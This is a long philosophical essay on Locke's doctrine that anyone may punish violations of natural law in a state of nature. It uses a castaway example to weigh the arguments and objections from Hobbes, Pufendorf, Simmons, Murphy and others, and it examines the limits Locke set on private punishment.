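# The natural executive right: who may enforce the law where no government can

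## Locke's claim and the terms it rests on

The natural executive right is a right to enforce the moral law where there is no government to do it. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) held that every human being has this right, and that it includes a right to punish. He wrote in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that where people share no government, "every one has the executive power of the law of nature". By the law of nature he meant a moral law that people can discover by reason and that binds them everywhere, whatever their rulers command. Later writers shortened his phrase. For example, lecture notes from Pomona College on the Locke scholar A. John Simmons use "natural executive right" as another name for the natural right to punish.

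In a simple example, three castaways from different countries, Ruth, Hugh and Martha, live on an island with no court and no ruler. One night Hugh takes the canoe that Ruth built and needs for fishing, and hides it. Martha has lost nothing and holds no office. On Locke's view, she has as much right as Ruth to punish Hugh. It is easy to grant that Ruth may try to get her canoe back, but harder to accept that Martha may punish Hugh, and Locke himself twice called the doctrine strange.

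Philosophers have argued about Locke's claim ever since. Immanuel Kant held that enforcement belongs to a public authority, and Robert Nozick, in the twentieth century, tried to show how a state could grow out of individuals who each begin with Locke's right. The question also has practical importance for sovereign states, which often have no court over them, and lately for developers of powerful AI, whom no world authority effectively controls.

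### Why Locke needed the claim

Locke was writing against Sir Robert Filmer (1588–1653), who defended the absolute power of kings. Eric Mack explains in *An Introduction to the Political Thought of John Locke* that Filmer wrote from the 1630s to the early 1650s, but publishers reissued many of his essays in 1679, when supporters and opponents of unlimited monarchy were again in conflict in England. Filmer's most systematic book first came out in 1680, according to Mack.

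In *Patriarcha, or the Natural Power of Kings*, Filmer derived the authority of kings from fatherhood. He argued that God made Adam lord over his children, and that each later generation was born subject to its fathers. In his account, kings either are the heirs of those first fathers or count as their heirs, so they rule whole peoples as a father rules a family. Filmer applied this even to kings who gained the crown by election or usurpation. The inheritance included power over life and death. As evidence, he cited Judah, who sentences his daughter-in-law Thamar to burn in the Book of Genesis. He listed judging capital crimes, along with making war and concluding peace, among the chief marks of sovereignty.

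For Filmer, then, the right to punish had to come from a higher authority, and people could not assume it on their own initiative. He wrote that God might use rebels to carry out a just sentence on a bad prince, but that the rebels still sinned because they acted without a commission.

Locke replied to all this in his *First Treatise*, and he opens the *Second Treatise* by summarizing his conclusions. Adam had no such authority. If he had, his heirs had no right to it. If they had, no law settles who the right heir is in every case. And if some law did, everyone has long since lost track of the eldest line. Filmer had partly conceded this last point by saying that Adam must always have exactly one next heir, even when nobody knows who it is. Locke concluded that no living ruler could derive any authority from this inheritance.

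In §3 Locke defines political power as a right to make laws with penalties of death and all lesser penalties, and to use the force of the community to carry them out, for the public good. He therefore had to explain where kings got the power to kill and imprison people if they did not inherit it, and he refused to say that it rests on force alone. *Political Philosophy Fall 2022*, another set of lecture notes, from Pomona College, points out that his own principles made the question harder. Locke thought that people have natural rights to life, health, liberty and possessions, which others have a duty to respect, and punishment takes away exactly those things.

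His solution was to begin with individuals. Each person has a power to punish before any government exists, and people hand it over when they form one. The order matters because Locke held that nobody can transfer a power that he does not have. If a government that rests on consent may punish a thief, the people who set it up must already have had some power to punish thieves. (He also had direct arguments for the right, from the purpose of the law of nature and from the equality of those under it.)

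The idea that political power comes from the people was already old. Cardinal Bellarmine, whom Filmer argued against in *Patriarcha*, placed power in the multitude as a whole, which had to bestow it on one ruler or a few. Locke placed the power to punish in each person separately. This much bolder claim also set him against the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, argued that punishment makes no sense apart from an established system of human law. If Pufendorf is right, Martha can hurt Hugh but not punish him. Locke's answer requires that there already be a law on the island for Hugh to break.

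### The law of nature

Locke states the core of that law in §6: since people are all equal and independent, no one ought to harm another in life, health, liberty or possessions. One reason he gives is that people are alike in their nature and faculties, so nobody exists for someone else's use. Another is that God made human beings and owns them, so whoever destroys one destroys God's property. Mack calls this second argument misdirected, because it would show that a murderer wrongs God, whereas Locke wants to establish that people have rights of their own. Mack seems right to judge the argument by what Locke needs from it. Ruth's complaint against Hugh is her own, and the argument from equality accounts for that better.

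The law also requires more than leaving others alone. Everyone must preserve himself and, where his own preservation is not at stake, the rest of mankind as far as he can. Simmons, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds both duties in §6, along with duties not to take another's life and not to do what tends to destroy others. Libertarian readers play down the duties to preserve. Locke thought morality was capable of proof, but he never derived the law from first premises or gave a complete list of what it requires. These omissions hardly matter for the theft of a canoe, but they matter a good deal when honest people disagree about who has wronged whom.

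### The state of nature as a relation

For Locke, two parties are in a state of nature when they have no common judge, meaning an authority to which both can appeal and whose decision binds both. One person can therefore be in a state of nature with some people and not with others. If two English sailors land on the island, each can take a complaint against the other to an English court, so they have a common judge. Neither shares a judge with Hugh, who comes from another country. The term does not depend on a date or a place, though Locke did believe that some peoples had lived without government, and he cited a report that there was none in many parts of America.

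As Simmons stresses, the term "state of nature" therefore describes only the rights and duties people have toward one another. Ruth and Hugh could be in a state of nature whether they are rich or poor, friendly or hostile.

Locke's own examples in §14 show how far this reaches:

- Two men on a desert island, from Garcilaso de la Vega's history of Peru, barter with each other. There is no authority of any kind near them.
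- A Swiss and an Indian meet in the woods of America. The Swiss presumably has magistrates at home, but they have no authority over the Indian, so the two are in a state of nature with each other.
- The rulers of independent countries each govern people who do have a common judge. Over the rulers themselves there is none. Locke used this example against critics who asked where anyone had ever lived in such a state: the world has always had independent rulers, he answered, so it has never been without people in a state of nature.

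Filmer had argued in *Patriarcha* that a king must stand above the laws, because there can be no laws without a supreme power to make them. In §§90–91, Locke agreed that an absolute monarch stands above the laws, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Since nobody can judge fairly between such a king and a subject he has wronged, the king is in a state of nature with everyone he rules. Locke granted that the king may provide courts for quarrels among his subjects. But a subject with a grievance against the king is worse off than Ruth, because Ruth may at least judge her own case and defend what is hers, and the subject may do neither. A strong ruler is therefore not enough to end the state of nature, which requires a common judge to whom both sides can appeal, even when the ruler is one of them.

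Locke says in §14 that an agreement ends the state of nature only if the parties agree to enter one community and make one body politic. Bargains and treaties do not end it. Suppose Ruth promises Hugh part of her catch in return for yams. The promise binds them both, because on Locke's view people owe each other truth and good faith as human beings, before they belong to any society. But if Hugh insists that he delivered the yams and Ruth denies it, the bargain gives them no one to settle the dispute. A treaty between princes likewise adds to what each owes the other but leaves each to judge whether the other has complied.

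Ruth and Hugh might agree to let Martha decide who owns the canoe. Commentators disagree about whether this would take them out of the state of nature. Many take the lack of a common judge to be Locke's whole definition of that state, which suggests that it would. Simmons thinks it would not, since an arbitrator whom two people choose for one dispute gains no power to, for instance, make laws for the public good. He points out that Locke says only that the lack of a common judge is enough to put people in a state of nature, not that having any sort of judge is enough to take them out. The text supports Simmons, since in §87 Locke describes people in civil society as having a common established law and a court with authority to decide their disputes and punish offenders, which is far more than Martha would have.

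### Defence, punishment, reparation and lawmaking

Hugh's theft raises separate but easily confused questions about what the others may do. Mack sometimes groups several of the answers under one name. In Mack (2022), *Inconveniences of the State of Nature and Their Remedy*, Abe tries to enslave Bea on an island. She may use force to stop him, and if he succeeds she may escape, make him compensate her and punish him. Mack counts all of these rights as the executive power of the law of nature. That is a fair use of Locke's phrase, but the rights differ in who holds them and when.

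**Defence** is a response to present force. Suppose Ruth wakes while Hugh is dragging the canoe away, and he comes at her with a club. He has begun what Locke calls a state of war, which arises from force, or a settled design of force, against someone who has no judge to turn to in time. Ruth may fight back, and Martha may join her. Locke even says that a victim may kill a robber who only wants money, because a man who uses force to get someone into his power gives them no reason to think he will take only their money.

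The right of self-defence holds under a government as well as in the state of nature. Locke's example is a thief in a country with courts. If the thief has already stolen everything I own, I must go to law. If he attacks me on the road for my coat, I may kill him, because the law cannot arrive in time and could not give me my life back afterwards. One can therefore accept a right of defence and reject private punishment. Richard Hooker, the Elizabethan theologian whom Locke quotes for support, came close to this position. In a passage that Locke prints beside §91, Hooker says that people always knew they might defend themselves against force, but that no one may reasonably decide his own rights and then act on the decision, since everyone is partial to himself.

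However, the boundary is less clear on the island than in a country with courts. Locke says the state of war between fellow citizens ends when the force stops, because the victim can then go to a judge. Where there is no judge, it continues until the aggressor offers peace on terms that repair the wrong and make the innocent party safe for the future. So Ruth's right to use force against Hugh may outlast the fight on the beach.

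**Punishment** aims to prevent future offenses. The next day Hugh is asleep, the canoe is hidden, and nobody is in immediate danger. If Martha now makes him suffer for the theft, her purpose has to be what Locke calls restraint, which means stopping Hugh from doing it again and deterring others. Locke gives this right to everyone because a thief is a danger to people in general. He also limits how much Martha may do and in what spirit she may do it.

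**Reparation** belongs to Ruth alone. She may demand the canoe back, or something of equal worth, and only she can waive that claim. Martha may help her recover it but may not claim it for herself. Locke uses the distinction between reparation and punishment to explain why a magistrate can pardon a crime when the public good does not require the penalty, but cannot cancel what the criminal owes to the victim. By the same reasoning, it seems that if Ruth forgives Hugh's debt, Martha still has the right to punish him. Locke's wording is loose in §8, where he names reparation and restraint together as the two reasons for which one person may lawfully harm another, and calls this punishment. By §§10–11 he has separated them into two distinct rights.

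Nobody on the island has the power of **lawmaking**. Martha may enforce the rule against theft because natural law already contains it. She may not order all canoes kept on the north beach after dark and then punish Hugh for leaving one on the south. In Locke's account, natural liberty means being under no human legislator, and the right to make new rules for other people arises only when they agree to set up a government.

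In practice it can be hard to tell enforcing a law from making one, since the law of nature is unwritten and each enforcer has to interpret it. In Mack's example, Bea waters new fields from a river and draws off so much that Abe's mill downstream stops working. She has wronged him only if he has a right to the river's flow, and two honest people could disagree about that. A neighbour who punished Bea would be applying a rule about water that she had never accepted and that no one had authority to lay down. The theft of the canoe avoids this difficulty only because everyone, including Hugh, knows whose canoe it was.

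## Why Locke thought anyone may punish a wrongdoer

Locke had to show that Martha, who lost nothing and holds no office, may punish Hugh for taking Ruth's canoe. The *Second Treatise*, the later half of Locke's *Two Treatises of Government*, offers three arguments for this. Two of them, both in §7, work together. One concludes that somebody must have a right to punish, and the other that if one person has it, everyone does. The third argument, in §9, starts from the fact that states punish foreigners.

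### A law that nobody may enforce

The opening argument of §7 has four steps:

1. The law of nature binds people who share no government, and it aims at the peace and preservation of mankind.
2. Any law that concerns people in this world is "in vain" if nobody has the power to execute it, and so to protect the innocent and restrain offenders.
3. The law of nature is not in vain.
4. Therefore somebody in the state of nature has the power to execute it.

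Locke never states the third step, probably because he thought it too obvious. He took the law to come from an "infinitely wise maker", who would hardly issue a pointless one. A reader who does not appeal to God needs some other reason to accept the step, since Hugh could have wronged Ruth even if nobody has a right to punish him for it.

But bringing God in creates a problem too, because a divine lawgiver can punish offenders himself. Pufendorf wrote in *On the Power of Life and Death*, a chapter of his handbook *On the Duty of Man and Citizen*, that a person who lives in natural liberty, with no superior but God, is liable to divine punishment only. Locke could not easily dismiss this view because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he wrote in several places that law requires a legislator with authority. If the will of a superior makes the law of nature a law, it is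 natural to suppose that the same superior reserves punishment for himself.

Locke's best answer is that the law of nature must be enforced "in this world" because it exists to keep people alive and safe here. If God punishes Hugh after death, the penalty comes too late for Hugh's next victim, and the prospect of it restrains Hugh now only if he believes in it. Locke's opponents could hardly object that God doesn't enforce his law through human beings, since they thought he had appointed kings to do it. They disagreed with Locke about which human beings could enforce it.

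Another objection grants that the law needs enforcement on earth but denies that this has to include punishment. Ruth may already defend her canoe and claim it back, and perhaps that is enough. Two remarks in §§11–12 suggest why Locke thought it was not. He says that no reparation can make up for a murder, and that a penalty should make the crime "an ill bargain to the offender", which restitution alone does not do. Suppose Hugh expects Ruth to find the canoe half the time, and the worst that can follow is that he gives it back. Then he gains a canoe half the time and otherwise ends up where he started, so stealing is worth a try. To be deterred, he must also expect a penalty, on top of returning the canoe, that is worse for him than losing a canoe of his own.

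This is a good reason to want punishment on the island, but it doesn't show that anyone has a right to inflict it. It would also be useful if Martha could make rules about where people keep their canoes, and Locke denies that she may. He infers the right to punish from the need for punishment because he thinks a wise lawgiver who sets an end also provides the means. Without that premise, the argument shows only that people in a state of nature have a lot to gain from enforcement.

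Another difficulty is that Hugh may be the strongest person on the island. Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, an eighteenth-century Genevan jurist, recognized this problem when he restated Locke's argument in *Of the power of the sovereign over the lives and fortunes of his subjects*. He granted that an offender in the state of nature might hide from punishment or fight off those who came to inflict it, but answered that a right still exists when it is hard to exercise. That is true of rights in general, but it fits poorly with this argument, because a law seems as much in vain when nobody has the power to enforce it as when nobody has the right to.

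### What one may do, everyone may do

Even if somebody may punish Hugh, Locke still has to show that Martha may. He relies on equality in the state of nature, where he says nobody has natural superiority or jurisdiction over anyone else. If Ruth may punish Hugh but Martha may not, nothing seems to explain the difference on an island without ranks or offices. So everyone may do whatever one person may do to enforce the law. Locke allows in §4 that God could have set one person over the rest by a clear declaration, but he had already rejected Filmer's claim that God did so with Adam.

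Equality alone does not prove Locke's conclusion, because people would also be equal if no one had the right to punish. He needs the earlier argument to show that someone has that right.

The weak point is the claim that nothing distinguishes Ruth from Martha. Hugh took Ruth's canoe, which distinguishes her even though it gives her no higher rank. Locke accepts that such differences matter elsewhere. Only Ruth may claim reparation, and if Hugh had promised her yams, only she could demand them. People of equal status can have different rights because different things have happened to them, so the right to punish might likewise belong only to the victim.

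Locke replies in §8 that a crime is "a trespass against the whole species". Hugh has shown that he does not live by the rule that keeps everyone safe, so Martha has reason to fear for her own belongings. On this view, Ruth and Martha have different claims over the canoe but face the same danger from Hugh, and punishment responds to that danger. This argument fits a thief better than it fits some worse offenders, such as a man who kills his brother over an inheritance and may be no threat to anyone else.

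In *The Authority to Punish*, the political philosopher Luise Müller (2024) uses the same premise of equality to raise a problem for private punishment. She argues that equals in a state of nature would have to exercise the right to punish competitively, which does not fit their equal status as moral authorities. Suppose Martha thinks that Hugh should do ten days of extra work and Ruth thinks twenty. If Martha acts first and declares the matter closed, her judgment prevails over Ruth's only because she was faster. If both act, Hugh works thirty days, which neither of them thought right. Müller concludes that equals have reason to leave the state of nature and let an impartial institution exercise the right for them, not that the right is an illusion. Locke also wanted people to do this, but mainly because of bias and passion, whereas Martha and Ruth could have this problem even if both were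 perfectly fair.

### Whether equals can punish one another

Both arguments from §7 assume that punishment can take place between equals at all. Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) and Pufendorf thought that it could not.

In chapter 28 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined punishment as an evil that a public authority inflicts on someone whom the same authority judges to have broken the law, in order to make people readier to obey. By this definition, private revenge is not punishment, because it does not come from public authority. Hobbes also classed some harm done by a public authority as hostility, not punishment. This included harming someone without condemning him first, or for an act that no law yet forbade, and harming declared enemies, who are not subject to the law and so cannot break it. Nothing Martha does to Hugh would count as punishment under Hobbes's definition.

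A definition does not settle what Martha may do, though. Locke could give up the word "punishment" and still hold that she may deliberately hurt Hugh for what he did, to deter him and others from doing it again. Hobbes himself thought that people without a government may hurt each other, because everyone then has a right to everything, including a right to kill anyone whose death he thinks necessary for his own preservation. He even derived the sovereign's power to punish from this right. The subjects lay down theirs and the sovereign keeps his, so the power "was not given, but left to him".

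Hobbes and Locke disagree more deeply about whether Hugh has wronged anyone. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, a natural right in Hobbes is a liberty, which permits its holder to act but imposes no duty on others. Ruth is free to keep the canoe and Hugh is free to take it, so he breaks no obligation to her by doing so. Martha may attack him if she is afraid of him, whether or not he has taken anything. Hobbes accepted the harsh result that a commonwealth may harm even an innocent foreigner for its own benefit, as long as it breaks no agreement. In Locke, rights bind other people, so Ruth has a complaint against Hugh, but Locke must explain why Hugh's own rights do not protect him from Martha.

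Pufendorf is the more difficult opponent, because he agreed with Locke about much more. In *On the Power of Life and Death* he defined punishment as an evil that an authority imposes by force in view of a past offence. The wounds a man receives in battle are not punishments, he said, because no authority orders them. Rulers gained the power to punish when people set up authority, since the safety of communities required it. But Pufendorf, like Locke, thought the purpose of punishment was to prevent wrongs by reforming the offender, frightening others, or making the offender unable to do more harm. People on an island without a ruler need this protection too. If the need for safety gives rulers the power to punish, why would it not also give that power to individuals?

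Burlamaqui sided with Locke here. Punishment in general does not require a sovereign, he wrote, and it makes no difference whether we call the individual's right a power of punishing or a kind of right of war. He was right that the name matters little, but authority makes a difference to what the offender owes. By his own account, a criminal whom a court has properly tried and convicted has a duty to undergo the sentence and may not resist it by violence. Nothing in Locke's arguments puts Hugh under such a duty to Martha. She may be free to punish him, but she is not his judge, and if he honestly believes that the canoe is his, he will think himself free to fight her off. Pufendorf's position therefore contains a truth that survives even if Martha does nothing wrong. She can hurt Hugh, but she cannot oblige him to accept it. (Hobbes would have been unimpressed by this contrast. According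 to Schrock (1991), in *The Rights To Punish and Resist Punishment in Hobbes's Leviathan*, he was the first political thinker to say that a guilty subject may resist even lawful punishment, and this caused a crisis in his theory.)

Locke answers the claim that punishment requires a superior by arguing that crime changes the offender's standing. In §8 he says that "one man comes by a power over another" because the offender has abandoned the rule of reason. In §10 he calls the offender "a noxious creature", and in §11 he says people may destroy a murderer as they would a lion or a tiger. However, Locke cannot have meant the comparison with animals to cover all punishment. People kill a tiger to be safe from it, but Locke wants punishment to make the offender repent, which makes sense only for someone who can still follow reasons. The offender must therefore lose enough standing that others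 may hurt him, but keep enough that they may not do whatever they like to him.

Scholars disagree about how original Locke's doctrine was, since Hugo Grotius had defended a natural right to punish earlier in the century. *Locke on Punishment, Property and Moral Knowledge* (2009) disagrees with the many commentators who deny Locke's originality, and argues that the doctrine matters because it departs from earlier moral and political theory. The contrast with Pufendorf at least helps explain why Locke expected readers to find the doctrine strange.

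### What the punishment of foreigners proves

In §9 Locke turns to those readers and asks them to explain something that they already accept. His argument runs:

1. A state may punish a foreigner for a crime committed in its territory, and may even put him to death.
2. A state's power to make laws comes from its own members and does not extend to foreigners. To an Indian, the lawmakers of England, France or Holland are "men without authority".
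3. So the state's right to punish the foreigner does not come from its power to make laws.
4. The only other right it could be using is one that any person naturally has over any other.
5. Therefore everyone naturally has a right to punish.

This was a shrewd argument against Filmer. If the king of England rules the English as a father rules his children, it is unclear what entitles him to hang a visiting Frenchman.

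Simmons objects that Locke had already explained the case in another way. According to the notes from Pomona College, he argues that people who enter a country tacitly consent to obey its laws, so the state may punish them as it punishes citizens. Locke supports this reading in §119, where he says that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even by lodging there for a week or travelling on the highway, tacitly consents to its laws and must obey them for as long as he does so. If that is right, the laws of England do apply to the visiting Indian, and the second premise is false on Locke's own account.

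Locke's argument can survive this objection in a reduced form. Some foreigners never choose to come, such as a sailor cast ashore by a storm or a captive brought in chains. Consent also seems unable to explain the death penalty, which §9 mentions first. Locke says in §6 that nobody is at liberty to destroy himself, so a traveller has no power over his own life to give a state by using its roads. Burlamaqui also doubted that the criminal's supposed consent could justify punishment, especially capital punishment. He traced the state's power to a right that individuals had over wrongdoers, and Locke's citizens could use such a right against foreigners too.

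A modern reader is more likely to say that a state has jurisdiction over everyone in its territory, even without their consent. Whether this makes the natural right unnecessary depends on where territorial jurisdiction comes from. Suppose it comes from the citizens' ownership of their land. A householder can set rules for guests, throw out a guest who steals and demand the stolen goods back. But owning the house does not seem to give her a right to lock the thief in the cellar for a year. Ownership would explain why a state can make rules for visitors and expel them, but not why it can imprison them.

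Alternatively, a state might have jurisdiction over its territory because people who live side by side need a single public authority over everyone present, an idea Kant developed. Its jurisdiction would then not depend on anything individuals own or hand over. It could punish visitors and citizens alike, and Locke's fourth premise would be false. Locke would reject this account because he thought political power comes only from individuals who transfer it. His argument should therefore convince people who share that belief, but people who start from public authority can explain the punishment of visitors differently.

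Territory also explains some things better than the natural right does. A foreign driver has to pay a parking fine, although parking in the wrong place breaks no law of nature. States normally try only the thefts that happen within their own borders, whereas a right that belongs to everyone would apply regardless of borders. Simmons accepts that borders don't matter for serious wrongs. In *Locke on the Death Penalty* (1994), he observes that outsiders never agreed to leave punishment to the local magistrate, and he takes this to support procedures such as the Nuremberg trials.

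Simmons also objects that a state with a natural right to punish foreigners would not need its own citizens to give it a right to punish them. The lecturer whose notes Pomona College hosts replies that Locke's view implies this, since if anyone may punish a thief, so may the state, whoever the thief is. In further notes, the lecturer suggests that citizens give up their own liberty to punish, leaving only the state free to do so. This is close to what Hobbes said about the sovereign. The reply is reasonable, but it means that consent explains the state's monopoly on punishment more than its permission to punish.

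### The right to preserve mankind and the offender's forfeiture

None of the three arguments fully explains why Martha may do to Hugh what would be wrong to do to Ruth. In *Locke and the right to punish* (1991) and his later work on Locke, Simmons separates two explanations that Locke conflated.

One of Locke's reasons is that everyone has a right to preserve mankind, and so to restrain people who endanger it. Hugh's theft shows that he is such a person, and a penalty makes him and others less likely to steal. Müller (2019), in *International Crimes and the Right to Punish*, calls this reasoning consequentialist, because the protection it gives others justifies the harm to Hugh.

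The other explanation is forfeiture, meaning that Hugh has lost some of his rights by doing wrong. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2024* (2024) explains that Hugh's right to his liberty consists partly in other people's duty not to take it from him, so if he forfeits the right, they no longer have the duty and may punish him. Forfeiting a right is different from giving it away. Ruth can give Martha her fishing net only if she means to, and she does nothing wrong by giving it. Hugh forfeits rights by acting wrongly, whether or not he means to lose them.

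The explanations can give different answers about who may punish. If punishment is justified because it preserves mankind, everyone may punish, since everyone has a right to preserve mankind. If it is justified because Hugh has forfeited his rights, the answer depends on whom he has forfeited them to. Müller reports that Simmons found passages in Locke suggesting that an offender forfeits rights only to the victim. Only Ruth would then have a right to punish Hugh, although she could enlist willing helpers. Müller calls this a special right to punish, which arises from a particular wrong, and contrasts it with a general right, which each person has whether or not the crime harmed them.

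Locke's text gives some support both to the view that only a particular person may punish a wrongdoer and to the view that anyone may. In §23 he writes that when a man forfeits his life to another by an act that deserves death, the other may delay killing him and put him to work. In §172 he describes an aggressor forfeiting his life in a similar way. But in §§7–8 he gives everyone the right to punish, and Simmons says in *Locke on the Death Penalty* that this is Locke's more general view and the more defensible one.

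Murder shows why Locke thought the right to punish could not belong only to victims. If Hugh kills Ruth and only victims may punish, nobody may punish him, and he is better off than if he had only injured her. Locke says in §11 that everyone has the power to kill a murderer. He cites Cain, who feared after killing his brother Abel that anyone who found him would kill him.

We can also combine forfeiture with a general right by saying that Hugh loses some of his rights against everyone. Simmons seems to favour something close to this, since the notes from Pomona College report that he prefers forfeiture to the right to preserve mankind as the foundation. But if Hugh breaks a bargain with Ruth, she may stop keeping her side of it, while Martha must still keep any bargain she has made with him. The view therefore has to explain why his theft from Ruth should release Martha from her duties to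 him. The best answer draws on Locke's remark that the offender lives by a different rule. The law of nature protects everyone on the same terms, so Hugh cannot fairly claim its full protection against Martha while refusing it to Ruth. That seems persuasive for theft and violence, but less so for a wrong that is a private matter between two people.

The explanations also differ on which offences anyone may punish. Simmons mainly worries, according to the same notes, that the right to preserve mankind would not explain a right to punish every crime. Suppose Hugh takes one yam from Ruth's large store, or commits his theft on his deathbed and nobody else will ever hear of it. Punishing him would probably not preserve anyone. But Locke insists in §12 that people in the state of nature may punish lesser breaches too, and may punish any offence there as far as a commonwealth could. Pufendorf, starting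 from the same preventive aim, listed things that human courts should leave alone, including very small lapses that nobody can avoid.

Locke might reply that even a small theft reveals a dangerous attitude, but in the case of the yam this is an exaggeration. A better reply applies the aim of preservation to general rules rather than single acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons himself thinks Locke sometimes uses the principle this way, to work out people's more specific rights and duties. A rule that lets people punish all theft may keep everyone safer than one that requires them to judge each time whether a penalty would do any good, since thieves would always claim to be the exception. But Locke would still have to show that the best rule covers every offence, and Pufendorf's list gives some reason to doubt that it does.

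Forfeiture can explain why Hugh may be punished for stealing even a yam: he has wronged Ruth, so he may lose something, however small the theft. It is harder to say how much he loses. The Pomona lecturer, wondering how a state could come to punish breaches of merely civil law, hopes that jaywalkers do not forfeit all their rights. Forfeiture also gives nobody a reason to punish. It explains why Martha would not wrong Hugh by making him suffer, but not what would be gained by it.

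The right to preserve mankind has the opposite gap. If it alone justified punishment, it is hard to see why Martha would have to punish someone guilty. Suppose Hugh has disappeared into the hills, and she could frighten him into honesty by falsely accusing and flogging another castaway. That might prevent as many thefts as a deserved penalty would. Locke forbids it, since he allows people to take away another's life or goods only "to do justice on an offender". The two explanations therefore work best together. Forfeiture determines whom Martha may harm without wronging them, and the preservation of mankind gives her a purpose, and a reason to stop once she has achieved it.

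### Murphy's paradox

Even if this is right, Locke also wants the individual's right to punish to account for the government's power to punish. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy thinks it cannot. Murphy (1969), *A paradox in Locke's Theory of Natural Rights*, argues that on any acceptable interpretation, one of Locke's central natural rights fails to justify the move from a society without government to a government responsible to its citizens. This objection is separate from the familiar complaint that Locke asserts natural rights without proving them.

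Murphy accepts that punishment can exist without a government. A father can punish his son, he points out, but a son cannot punish his father, however much he harms him. Punishment requires some hierarchy of authority, which a family has but Locke's state of nature lacks, because all adults there are equals. And any right to punish that does exist outside government, such as a parent's, is not plausibly the one that becomes civil punishment when people entrust it to a ruler.

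This suggests a dilemma. If the right that individuals hold is a right to punish in the full sense, Martha does not have it and has nothing to hand over. If it is only a right to harm people to prevent crime, perhaps she has it, but handing it over would not give a government the authority of a court. Murphy adds that Locke's natural punishment is in many important respects like "tellishment", a practice that John Rawls invented in a 1955 essay. Officials who practise tellishment may condemn an innocent person when they think this will deter enough crime. Rawls argued that it would be irrational to adopt such a practice, because nobody could know whether the people condemned were guilty, or whether they themselves would be next.

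The comparison is unfair to Locke in one respect, since his enforcers may punish only offenders. But it is fair in another, because the island has no public finding of guilt and no penalty announced in advance. When the others see Hugh with a bruised back, they have only Martha's word that he deserved it, and they may well wonder whether they could be punished too.

Locke could answer the dilemma by denying that the natural right has to contain everything a court has. When people form a commonwealth, they also agree to common laws and a common judge, and these supply the authority that Martha lacks. The natural right supplies a permission to harm offenders that does not depend on their agreement. On this account, Murphy is right that civil punishment is more than private punishment transferred to the state, but the private right still has a use. Locke needs it above all for the death penalty,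 which on his view consent cannot justify. A reader who rejects the death penalty, or who thinks people can consent to it, has much less need of the natural right to explain what courts do.

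## The limits Locke set on private punishment

Locke limits what Martha may do to Hugh. In §§7–13 of the *Second Treatise* he says what people in the state of nature may punish, how severely, for what purpose, and what happens when they get it wrong. He adds more limits in his chapter on conquest (§§175–196), which covers what the winner of a just war may do to the losers. That chapter applies to castaways as well as armies, since in §183 Locke explains the winner's rights through the example of one man who has injured another.

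Children below the age of reason do not have the right to punish, and presumably neither do madmen or people who are themselves making war, according to a remark by Simmons that Suess quotes in *Punishment in the State of Nature*.

### There must be an offence

Martha may punish only someone who has broken the law of nature. If Hugh refuses to help her build a hut, and she can manage without him, he has broken no duty, so she may not punish him, however selfish she thinks he is.

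It is harder to say whether Martha may punish every breach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke's early *Essays on the Law of Nature*, which he never published, says the law requires people to praise and honour God. If any breach will do, Martha could flog Hugh for not praying. Locke's law of nature also forbids suicide, and in §10 he says that a crime "commonly" injures some particular person, which implies that some crimes do not. Suess reads the doctrine more narrowly and counts people as offenders only if they have damaged another person's life, health, liberty or property. This fits the purpose Locke gives for punishment in §7, to stop people from invading each other's rights and hurting each other. It also fits his later view that nobody should use force to make people religious.

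### How much punishment, and for what purpose

Once Martha has captured Hugh, Locke denies her any "absolute or arbitrary power" over him (§8). She would break this limit by keeping him tied up and beating him whenever she was in a bad mood, or by throwing dice to decide the number of blows. She would also become an aggressor, because Locke says that whoever tries to get another person into his absolute power puts himself in a state of war with that person (§17).

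The penalty may go only as far as "calm reason and conscience" dictate. This seems to limit what Martha does more than what she feels. She may be furious with Hugh and still set him the ten days of work she would have chosen when calm, but she may not raise it to thirty out of anger. Anger makes it hard to tell the difference, though, and Locke thought such bias a main reason for having governments.

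The penalty must also be proportionate, which for Locke means as much as will serve for reparation and restraint. In §12 he says that lesser offences should not all be punished with death, but just severely enough to make the crime a bad bargain, give the offender cause to repent and frighten others. If making Hugh work for ten days would do that, Martha exceeds the limit by breaking his fingers.

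Locke uses the verb "retribute" for all this, and scholars disagree about whether he thought that wrongdoers should suffer simply because they deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Simmons takes the passage in §8 as evidence that Locke combined retribution with prevention. The Locke scholar Alex Tuckness replies that seventeenth-century writers often used such words in theories that reject what we now call retribution. He adds that in his writings on toleration, education and religion, Locke consistently justifies punishment on other grounds. A passage that Suess quotes from Locke's *Second Letter Concerning Toleration* supports Tuckness. In it, Locke says that the punisher must have the authority to punish and that the punishment must be directly useful for some greater good. Suffering that Hugh deserves but that helps nobody would fail the second condition.

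The answer affects how much Hugh may have to suffer. If the right penalty is whatever deters, offences that are easy to hide need heavier penalties. If Hugh expects Ruth to find her stolen canoe half the time, a penalty worse than losing one canoe is enough. If he expects her to find it only one time in ten, the penalty must be worse than losing nine, though the theft is no more wicked. A principle of desert could cap the penalty, but if Tuckness is right, the only limit is that Martha may do no more than prevention requires.

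The philosopher David Lyons, in a review of Nozick, objected that if everyone may punish, people could batter an offender "again and again for a single dereliction". Suess reports a good answer from Daniel Farrell, who argues that each person's right to punish lasts only until the wrongdoer has suffered a certain amount, which depends on what deterrence requires. If Ruth has already made Hugh work for ten days and that is enough, Martha may add nothing. Farrell's answer follows directly from §8, but it does not help when Ruth and Martha disagree about how much is enough, the problem Müller raised.

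### Taking reparation

Only Ruth is entitled to compensation for the canoe, so Martha is stealing if she helps collect it and keeps Hugh's spear as a reward. Ruth may take what Hugh owes her from his goods or his labour (§§10–11), but taking more than she lost is also stealing.

Locke lets a victim take an attacker's property only to the extent of the damage suffered, even where this looks odd. In §182 he says that a victim may kill a thief who attacks him on the highway, but may not take the thief's money and let him go, because that would be robbery. The thief forfeits his life by using force, but not his property.

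### Answering for a wrong judgment

Locke states his remedy for people who punish wrongly in part of one sentence in §13. After granting that people will often judge their own cases unfairly, he argues that absolute monarchy is worse, because in the state of nature nobody has to submit to an unjust judgment, and anyone who judges wrongly "is answerable for it to the rest of mankind".

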